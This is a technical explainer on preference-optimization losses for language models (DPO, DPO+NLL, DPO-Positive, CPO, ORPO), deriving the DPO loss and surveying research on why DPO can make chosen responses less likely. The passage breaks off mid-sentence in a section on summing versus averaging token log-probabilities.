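# Preference objectives with a built-in supervised loss: ORPO, CPO, DPO-Positive and regularized DPO

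## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the supervised loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model judged better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to these comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

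DPO training can make the better response of a pair less probable, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Four modified losses include terms that work against this effect, though not all of them were designed to do so. DPO+NLL adds the supervised loss to DPO. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the better response has become less probable than under the starting model. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) also include a supervised loss, but they do not use the frozen copy of the starting model that DPO needs.

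### The likelihood of a response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the usual name for the language model in training.

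The factors are below one, so the product shrinks as the response grows. Twenty tokens at 0.8 apiece have a joint probability of about 0.012; two hundred such tokens have one of about $4\times10^{-20}$. Some losses therefore use the length-averaged likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big)$$

The product of the token probabilities and their geometric mean can rank responses differently. Five tokens at 0.5 each have a higher product than twenty tokens at 0.8 each (0.031 versus 0.012), but a lower geometric mean (0.5 versus 0.8). *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the DPO variants by their components, explains that DPO and CPO compare products while ORPO compares geometric means. Taking the geometric mean divides the log-probability by length, which shrinks the gradient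 that a long response contributes. This also matters for ORPO because it uses odds, $p/(1-p)$, and if $p$ were a product over hundreds of tokens, the denominator would be indistinguishable from one.

### The supervised loss and what it leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to reproduce given responses. On preference data those are the better, or chosen, responses $y_w$, and the loss is their negative log-likelihood (NLL), averaged over the data set $\mathcal{D}$:

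$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, sum the token log-probabilities in the supervised loss, while Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, divide that sum by the number of tokens. This difference changes how much long responses count and how much weight the supervised loss has relative to the other terms in the objective.

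The supervised loss does not include the rejected response $y_l$. Raising the probability of the chosen response's token at some position lowers the total probability of the other tokens, since probabilities sum to one, but the loss does not depend on which of those tokens appear in the rejected response. Rejected responses also tend to resemble chosen ones in subject and style, so training on the chosen response can raise the probability of the rejected one too. Hong and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning OPT-350M, a small language model, only on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, a set of dialogue comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose together with that of the chosen ones, and sometimes ended up higher.

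Xu and colleagues also objected that training a translation model to imitate human reference translations ties its quality to theirs, and the references are not always good. One automatic scorer rated the output of their starting model above the human reference in 73% of cases for translation into English, but in only 42% for translation out of English.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

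A preference pair supplies the signal that the supervised loss lacks. It consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the original DPO recipe, the supervised model writes both responses and people pick the one they prefer. Machine labels are also common. Zhao and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a reward model, and used the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. A rejected response is not necessarily bad, since the label only means that it was judged worse than the chosen one.

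To turn comparisons into a loss, DPO needs an account of how they arise. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference in reward decides how often one response beats another:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

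### From reward maximization to the DPO loss

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which training started:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree. Beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model.

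Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into a minimization, and the reward can then move into the denominator of the log-ratio:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big]=\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)-\log Z(x)$$

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

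$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward and then renormalized.

Computing $\pi^*$ directly is hopeless in practice, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

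$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is the probability of the labeller's choice in terms of policy probabilities alone. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]$$

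The quantity $m$ is the margin. The loss falls as it grows.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO derivation assumes the policy can represent any distribution. They prove that the step from reward to policy no longer strictly holds when training is constrained, for example by early stopping or weight decay, and real training runs nearly always have some such constraint. The exact equivalence with RLHF also assumes that the pairs came from the reference model, which is false whenever developers reuse a public data set written by other models. In practice, then, DPO is rarely exactly equivalent to RLHF, even before another term is added to its loss.

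### What the reference model and beta do

The gradient of the DPO loss shows the division of labour:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The difference in the inner brackets gives the direction of the update for a pair and does not involve the reference model. The reference model's log-probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they only shift each pair's margin by a fixed amount, which makes the margin zero when the policy and the reference model agree. They agree at the start of training, so every pair begins with weight $\sigma(0)=0.5$. The weight then falls for pairs whose margin grows and rises towards one for pairs whose margin becomes negative. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected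 ones without this weighting, and on summarization the model produced long strings of the word "when".

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the reference model. The DPO loss does not compute a KL divergence. It uses log-ratios for two responses per prompt and does not directly constrain any other response.

Beta scales the log-probability differences inside the sigmoid. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. A pair's weight falls to 0.05 when the margin reaches about 2.9. That takes a relative shift of about 29 units of log-probability at a beta of 0.1 and about 6 at 0.5, so with a small beta the policy can move much further before a pair has little effect. Hu and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, a very large beta returns the reference model and a beta near zero puts all probability on a single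 best response. Their result requires preference probabilities strictly between zero and one, but many data sets have only one label per pair. The observed rate is then exactly one, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of beta.

### The form that the later losses share

DPO+NLL, DPOP, CPO and ORPO all combine a preference term, which rewards a larger gap between chosen and rejected, with something that acts on the chosen response by itself. Schematically:

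$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big]}_{\text{preference term}}+\ \alpha\cdot\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[A_\theta(x,y_w)\big]}_{\text{acts on the chosen response}}$$

When $A_\theta=-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, the second part is the supervised term. DPOP puts its penalty inside the sigmoid, and ORPO's adjustable weight multiplies the preference term instead of the supervised term. The margin may or may not include a reference model. Leaving it out saves memory and processing time, both of which are doubled by DPO's second model, according to Xu and colleagues.

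| Loss | Reference model | Likelihood in the preference term | What acts on the chosen response | Usual starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | product | nothing separate | after SFT |
| DPO+NLL | yes | product | supervised term | after SFT |
| DPOP | yes | product | penalty, only after a fall below the reference model | after SFT |
| CPO | no | product | supervised term | after SFT |
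| ORPO | no | length-averaged | supervised term | base model |

Tuning beta cannot replace the supervised loss, as Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, where they derive a DPO+NLL loss called Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). For any one pair, beta changes only the size of the DPO gradient, whereas adding a supervised term changes the gradient's direction, because the term raises the probability of the chosen response regardless of the rejected one.

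### One run or one loss

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order of training as supervised fine-tuning until the model answers fluently, followed by a further round on preferences. ORPO combines these steps into a single stage. Hong and colleagues start from a base model, which has had only its initial training on raw text, and train it in one run with no supervised warm-up.

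CPO, DPOP and DPO+NLL can look single-stage because one formula holds both an imitation aim and a preference aim. Their usual starting point has already had supervised training, however. Xu and colleagues applied CPO to ALMA, a translation model whose makers had fine-tuned it first on text in single languages and then on human-written translations. Liu and colleagues likewise take a reference model that has been through SFT. With these losses the supervised term repeats or prolongs an earlier stage, and the earlier stage is still there. (To confuse matters, Rafailov and colleagues call DPO itself "single stage", meaning that it skips the reward model.)

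### Three candidate explanations

Adding a supervised term helps in some settings but not others. Zhao and colleagues found that adding one to a length-normalized DPO lowered their scores. When these losses do better than DPO, there are three possible reasons, and comparing trained models rarely shows which one is responsible, because a method such as ORPO differs from DPO in all the relevant respects at once.

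If the supervised term helps by keeping the chosen response likely, the gain should grow with how far DPO lowers that response's log-probability, and there should be no gain where DPO doesn't lower it. DPOP should also do about as well as a full supervised term, even though its penalty applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model.

Liu and colleagues give another explanation, that the gain comes from holding the policy close to the data more generally. A reward learned from a finite set of comparisons is unreliable for responses unlike those in the set, and a policy can drift towards such responses because their learned reward is mistakenly high. The resulting loss of true quality is called overoptimization. If this explanation is right, the benefit should depend on coverage, meaning how far the data contain the responses that a good policy would give,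 and it should be clearest when training runs long enough for the policy to drift. Imitating the chosen responses should do harm if they are worse than what the policy already writes. The theory also allows imitating other well-covered responses, such as those of the initial model, so a supervised term on those should help too, which the first explanation gives little reason to expect.

The remaining possible explanation is that the gain comes from removing the reference model or the separate supervised stage, as CPO and ORPO do. If so, removing the reference model from DPO, with no other change, should improve the result or at least save computation without reducing quality. One ORPO run from a base model should match or beat supervised training followed by preference training on the same data. DPO+NLL and DPOP keep both the reference model and the earlier supervised stage, so any improvement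 they show over DPO would need another cause.

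## Why DPO can make the chosen response less likely

The margin in the DPO loss is a difference of log-probabilities, so it can grow while both fall. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start at a log-probability of −100, and beta is 0.1. If training lowers the chosen response to −110 and the rejected one to −130, the margin rises from 0 to 2 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less likely. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen to −90 and the rejected one had fallen to −110.

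Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Probabilities sum to one, so if the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses falls, other responses gain what they lose. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

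### A loss with too many solutions

Liu and colleagues give a small example with no prompt and only three possible responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The data consist of one comparison, in which a beats b. Since a and b are equally probable under the reference model, its terms cancel and the DPO loss becomes

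$$\mathcal{L}=\log\!\Big(1+\Big(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

The loss is zero, its minimum, whenever *b* has zero probability and *a* has nonzero probability. One solution assigns 0.5 each to *a* and *c*, which raises the probability of the worst response from 0.10 to 0.50. Another assigns 0.01 to *a* and 0.99 to *c*. Response *c* does not occur in the data, and the loss does not limit its probability.

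The reference model does not rule these solutions out either. Hu and colleagues show that when each pair has a single label, the minimizers of the DPO loss are the same for every reference model and every positive beta. If the policy stays near the reference model in practice, it does so because of early stopping and similar limits on training.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. They add that the loss does not restore the chosen response's likelihood after it falls, because a pair with a wide margin has almost no weight in the gradient.

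The DPO loss allows the chosen response to become less likely, but doesn't by itself cause this. If the policy in the three-response example had a separate adjustable score for each response, gradient descent would raise the score of a, lower the score of b by the same amount and leave the score of c unchanged. The probability of a would rise towards one, and the probability of c would shrink. The probability of a can fall only if the scores are linked, as they are in a language model, where the responses share parameters.

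### How an update against one response moves the other

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what the sharing does in a single training step. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and the rejected log-probability. To first order, one DPO step on a pair changes the log-probabilities by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

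where $C$ is positive and combines the step size, beta and the pair's weight. The gap between the two changes is $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows as intended. But the chosen response falls whenever the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$.

Suppose the chosen gradient has a squared norm of 4, the rejected gradient has a squared norm of 9, and their inner product is 5. The chosen log-probability then changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. If the norms are swapped, both rise, the chosen by $4C$ and the rejected by $C$. Yuan and colleagues call the effect gradient entanglement. They often found that the rejected gradient was larger, which fits the common pattern of both log-probabilities falling. DPO produced that pattern when they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts.

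The formula shows that the chosen response's probability falls because the two gradients point in similar directions. Since it holds for any model, it doesn't explain why they do, which depends on the model and the data.

### Experiments with one prompt and one token

Earlier papers had attributed the drop in the chosen response's likelihood to limited model capacity, interference between many training pairs or many tokens, and the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment that ruled out most of these causes. Each prompt asks the model whether it agrees with a statement from the Persona data set, and the model must answer with a single token. They trained each model for one epoch on the chosen tokens and then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with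 different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no"; "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
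| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants differ only in capitalization or a leading space, which makes them separate tokens. So the largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign. The catastrophic cases came from pairs with similar meanings. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

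Base models without the supervised epoch behaved similarly, and so did models trained with IPO, a related preference loss that replaces the logistic function with a squared error.

### Why "Yes" can gain from "No" over "Never"

To predict the next token, a language model first computes a vector $h$ from the text so far, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, $W_z$, called its unembedding. The inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$ is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. For a pair of single tokens the normalizer cancels in the difference:

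$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\langle d,h\rangle,\qquad d=W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$$

A DPO step therefore moves $h$ in the direction $d$, which changes the logit of every token $z$ in the vocabulary in proportion to $\langle W_z,d\rangle$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" has the unembedding (−1, 1), "Never" (−2, 1) and "Yes" (1, 1). Then $d$ is (1, 0), because the subtraction cancels what the two negative answers share, and it points towards agreement. A unit step along $d$ lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so "No" increases relative to "Never", as the loss requires. But the step also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1.

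Razin and colleagues make this exact by treating the hidden embeddings and unembeddings as the trainable parameters, a simplification that ignores how the rest of the network produces $h$. In that setting the chosen token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$\langle W_{y_w},d\rangle-\sum_z\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,d\rangle+\big(1-\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\|h\|^2$$

The first two terms compare the change in the chosen token's logit with the average change over the vocabulary. Similar unembeddings for the chosen and rejected tokens make $\langle W_{y_w},d\rangle$ small or negative, and probable tokens whose unembeddings align with $d$ raise the average. The term with $\|h\|^2$ comes from updating the unembeddings and always raises the chosen token's probability. Displacement occurs when the first two terms together are negative enough to outweigh it.

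The tokens with the largest $\langle W_z,d\rangle$ gain the most. Unembeddings tend to encode meaning as directions, and Razin and colleagues often found that a large part of $d$ was perpendicular to the chosen token's vector. Tokens whose meaning has little to do with the chosen token can then gain probability.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

Each position in a response has its own hidden embedding, but all positions share the same token unembeddings. To lower the probability of a token in the rejected response, training subtracts a multiple of that position's hidden embedding from the token's unembedding. This changes the token's logit at every other position, in proportion to the inner product of the two positions' hidden embeddings. If the chosen and rejected responses produce similar hidden embeddings, much of the downward push on the rejected response also applies to the chosen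 one.

The exact result is a weighted sum of such inner products, with weights between −2 and 2 that depend on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found the weights to be mostly positive in the models and data they examined. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,y_{w,<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y_l|}h_{x,y_{l,<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,y_{w,<k}}\Big\|^2$$

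Here $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. The expression has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, but with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients.

A rejected response with more tokens than the chosen one can easily give a score well above zero, because hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another (over 99% of them for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated comparisons). For example, if the rejected sum points the same way as the chosen sum but has 1.5 times its norm, the score is half the squared norm of the chosen sum. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often the longer one.

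To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then took 512 pairs around each of the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained a separate model on each subset. The higher the percentile, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and on the lowest-scoring subsets it rose. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, nor the similarity of the final hidden embeddings alone predicted the falls. Results on AlpacaFarm, another preference data set, were similar.

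This is good evidence that the score identifies the pairs responsible, at least for these models. The score doesn't show which responses will gain probability. The theory also contains a formula for that, but Razin and colleagues concede that it is hard to turn into a general description of those responses.

### Pressure on responses that are already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the softmax function to explain where the lost probability goes. A gradient step that lowers a rejected token's log-probability raises each other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of these tokens gets the largest increase. After normalization, a token's probability rises only if its logit rose by more than the average.

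Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and training pushes down the third. Per unit of step size, the logits change by 0.80, 0.15 and −0.95. For a small step, a token gains probability only if its logit changes by more than the probability-weighted average, which here is 0.615. The top token therefore gains and the middle one loses, although training did not target it. If the probabilities were 0.50, 0.15 and 0.35 instead, the average change would be only 0.045 and both other tokens would gain. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is worst when the rejected response is already improbable, as it often is when another model or a person wrote the pair.

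They tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with 5,000 training pairs from each of two data sets. During DPO they tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text, and none of it became more likely. They also tracked the most probable token at each position of the chosen response, and the log-likelihood of that sequence rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Probability had moved to the tokens that were already most likely, which would also explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

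They derive a strange remedy, which is to run supervised training on the rejected responses too before DPO, so that these responses are no longer improbable when DPO pushes them down. In comparisons with the usual procedure, the resulting model won 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO, with ChatGPT as the judge. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% and 60%.

Later papers build on the squeezing effect but don't quite agree on what it covers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as one phenomenon and traces it to errors that grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes three effects: both responses losing probability, probability concentrating on confident outputs, and already unlikely outputs collapsing further.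 This distinction is useful because a chosen response can lose probability to something other than the model's most likely output. For models that handle images as well as text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to rejected responses that are easy to tell apart from the chosen ones. The weight of these pairs should shrink to almost nothing, but it often doesn't shrink enough.

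### A penalty computed on two responses

Guo and colleagues object that work on training dynamics overlooks a flaw in the loss itself. They rewrite the DPO loss, averaged over all the responses that a data-generating model might write, as a sum of two parts with the same total gradient:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathcal{B}\big(\tfrac12\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal{B}\big(\sigma(r_\theta(y_1)-r_\theta(y_2))\big)\Big)\Big]$$

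The score $s(y)$ is the average chance that $y$ beats another response, minus one half. $\mathcal{B}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $r_\theta$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The part with $s(y)$ acts on absolute probabilities and raises those of preferred responses. The KL part keeps the policy close to the reference model and needs no preference labels.

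Ordinary DPO estimates both parts from the labelled pairs alone. On a single pair, the KL part depends only on the gap between the two responses, so the total can stay the same when both probabilities fall. Guo and colleagues prove that if the KL part covers all responses and an optimum exists, the ratio of trained to reference probability is the same constant $C$ for every unlabelled response, above $C$ for preferred responses and below $C$ for dispreferred ones. This excludes the bad solution in the three-response example, where the preferred response a would have a ratio of 1.1 and the unlabelled response c a ratio of 5.

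Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis from the derivation of DPO in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They show that the same loss also follows from maximizing reward with a penalty that covers only the labelled responses. Each response adds $t\log t$ to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability, where $t$ is the ratio of policy to reference probability. The sum over every response is the usual KL divergence, but the sum over only two can be negative, and each term is lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. The optimum of this second problem therefore cuts both labelled responses to at most 37% of their reference probability if some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward. Such a response very likely exists, because only two responses per prompt are labelled.

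Pipano and colleagues' alternative loss, SquaredPO, replaces $t\log t$ with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs with each loss. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less. They acknowledge that their condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that the proof covers only optimal solutions, not the course of training.

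*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes an argument that the fall is inevitable. For responses drawn from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. After supervised training on the chosen responses, they resemble such draws, so their log-probability should also fall on average. The mathematics is right, but the average is over everything the reference model might write. A finite set of chosen responses can still become more likely, as happened in the low-CHES subsets.

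### Where the predictions differ

The explanations are easiest to tell apart when each response is a single token. In its simple form, the squeezing effect always raises the probability of the most likely output other than the rejected one. For Llama-3-8B trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", that output was the chosen token, yet its probability fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When both tokens follow the same prompt, the softmax terms in the two gradients cancel, so no squeezing remains unless the network links the tokens in some other way. Ren and Sutherland consider the findings of Razin and colleagues consistent with their own, and their full analysis does include a term for such links. However, that term, rather than the softmax function, has to account for the fall.

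Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO makes the chosen token more likely when each response is a single token, the opposite of what Razin and colleagues observed. Their proof assumes frozen hidden embeddings, which leaves only the $\|h\|^2$ term in the rate given earlier, so the two theories are compatible. The experiments are harder to reconcile. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, and the chosen answer became more likely when the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". Razin and colleagues used a different model, different tokens and one prompt instead of many, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

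When they added identical words after the label in the tweet experiment, the chosen response became less likely, and a longer ending lowered its probability further. They attribute this to DPO raising the probability of the shared words after "Positive" and lowering it after "Negative". If those words are less probable after the wrong label, the downward gradient is larger and carries over to the chosen response. This suggests that overlapping wording causes the drop, but edit distance did not predict it in UltraFeedback. As *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, several papers attribute the drop to similar pairs but measure similarity differently. Pairs that differ by one word have both shared wording and similar hidden embeddings, so the tweet experiment can't separate their effects. The UltraFeedback test can separate them, and its results favour hidden embeddings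 as the explanation.

Squeezing also implies that the chosen response should be less likely to lose probability when pairs are sampled from the policy itself, because their rejected responses are not improbable. Similar hidden embeddings, however, should lower its probability wherever the pairs come from. Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests using pairs of the models' own outputs, and the chosen refusals still lost probability. Displacement can therefore happen without improbable rejected responses, though they may make it worse.

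The flaw that Guo and colleagues and Pipano and colleagues describe is present in every preference pair, so it cannot explain why the likelihood of chosen responses falls in one subset of UltraFeedback and rises in another. It does explain why DPO fails to correct a fall once the margin between the chosen and rejected responses is wide. The near-universal decline after the first epoch is consistent with this, although gradients that stay entangled across epochs would produce the same pattern.

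## Protecting the chosen response inside DPO: a likelihood term or a one-sided penalty

DPO+NLL and DPO-Positive (DPOP) both strengthen DPO's push to make the chosen response more likely. DPO+NLL does this on every update, while DPOP does it only when the chosen response is less likely under the model being trained than under the reference model. Both use log-probabilities that DPO already computes, so they need almost no extra computation per step, but each adds a setting that developers have to tune.

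### The supervised term next to the DPO gradient

SLiC-HF, which appeared in the same month of 2023 as DPO, already combined a preference loss with a supervised loss. Its preference loss is a hinge, $\max(0,\delta-\text{gap})$, where the gap is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected response's, and $\delta$ is a target the developer sets in advance. The hinge loss widens the gap with constant strength until it reaches $\delta$, after which only the supervised term acts on the pair. In their classification of DPO variants, Zhao and colleagues list SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO as the methods with a supervised term.

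In 2024 several groups added the term to DPO itself, to stop the chosen response from losing probability. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, count among them the developers of Nemotron-4 340B, a language model that the chip company Nvidia released with open weights. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

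where $m$ is the DPO margin and $\alpha$ is the weight of the supervised term. Writing $s=\sigma(-m)$ for the weight that DPO gives a pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[(\beta s+\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta s\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

We can call the factor in front of each gradient the pull on that response, upward for the chosen response and downward for the rejected one. With a beta of 0.1 and $\alpha=1$, the upward pull at the start of training is 0.05 from the preference term plus 1 from the supervised term, while the downward pull is only 0.05. The preference term's contribution to each pull falls to 0.012 when the margin reaches 2 and to 0.0018 at a margin of 4, but the supervised term still adds 1 to the upward pull. Since $s$ cannot exceed one, the preference term cannot contribute more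 than 0.1 at this beta. Cho and colleagues conclude that with these common settings the supervised term outweighs the preference term on the chosen response by at least a factor of ten.

The supervised term has a constant weight, but its updates still shrink, because the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ gets smaller as the policy becomes more certain of each token in the chosen response. The supervised term therefore stops acting only when the policy reproduces that response with near certainty, whereas the DPO term stops acting once the gap is wide, whatever the two probabilities are.

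Adding the supervised term also removes the extra solutions of the DPO loss. In the earlier example with three responses, the DPO loss can be zero even if nearly all the probability is on the unlabelled response *c*. With a supervised term of any positive weight, the only minimum is a policy that always answers *a*. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the same minimum but changes the path training takes and how the policy trades off one prompt against another when it cannot fit them all.

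### Summing or averaging over tokens

The factor of ten holds for the loss as Cho and colleagues write it, which sums the token log-probabilities of the chosen response. Many implementations of supervised training average them instead, which makes the supervised pull $\alpha/|y_w|$. For a response of 200 tokens and the same stated weight of $\alpha=1$, that is 0.005, a tenth of the preference term's 0.05 at the start of training, so the preference term is now the stronger of the two.

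With averaging, the two pulls on the chosen response are equal when

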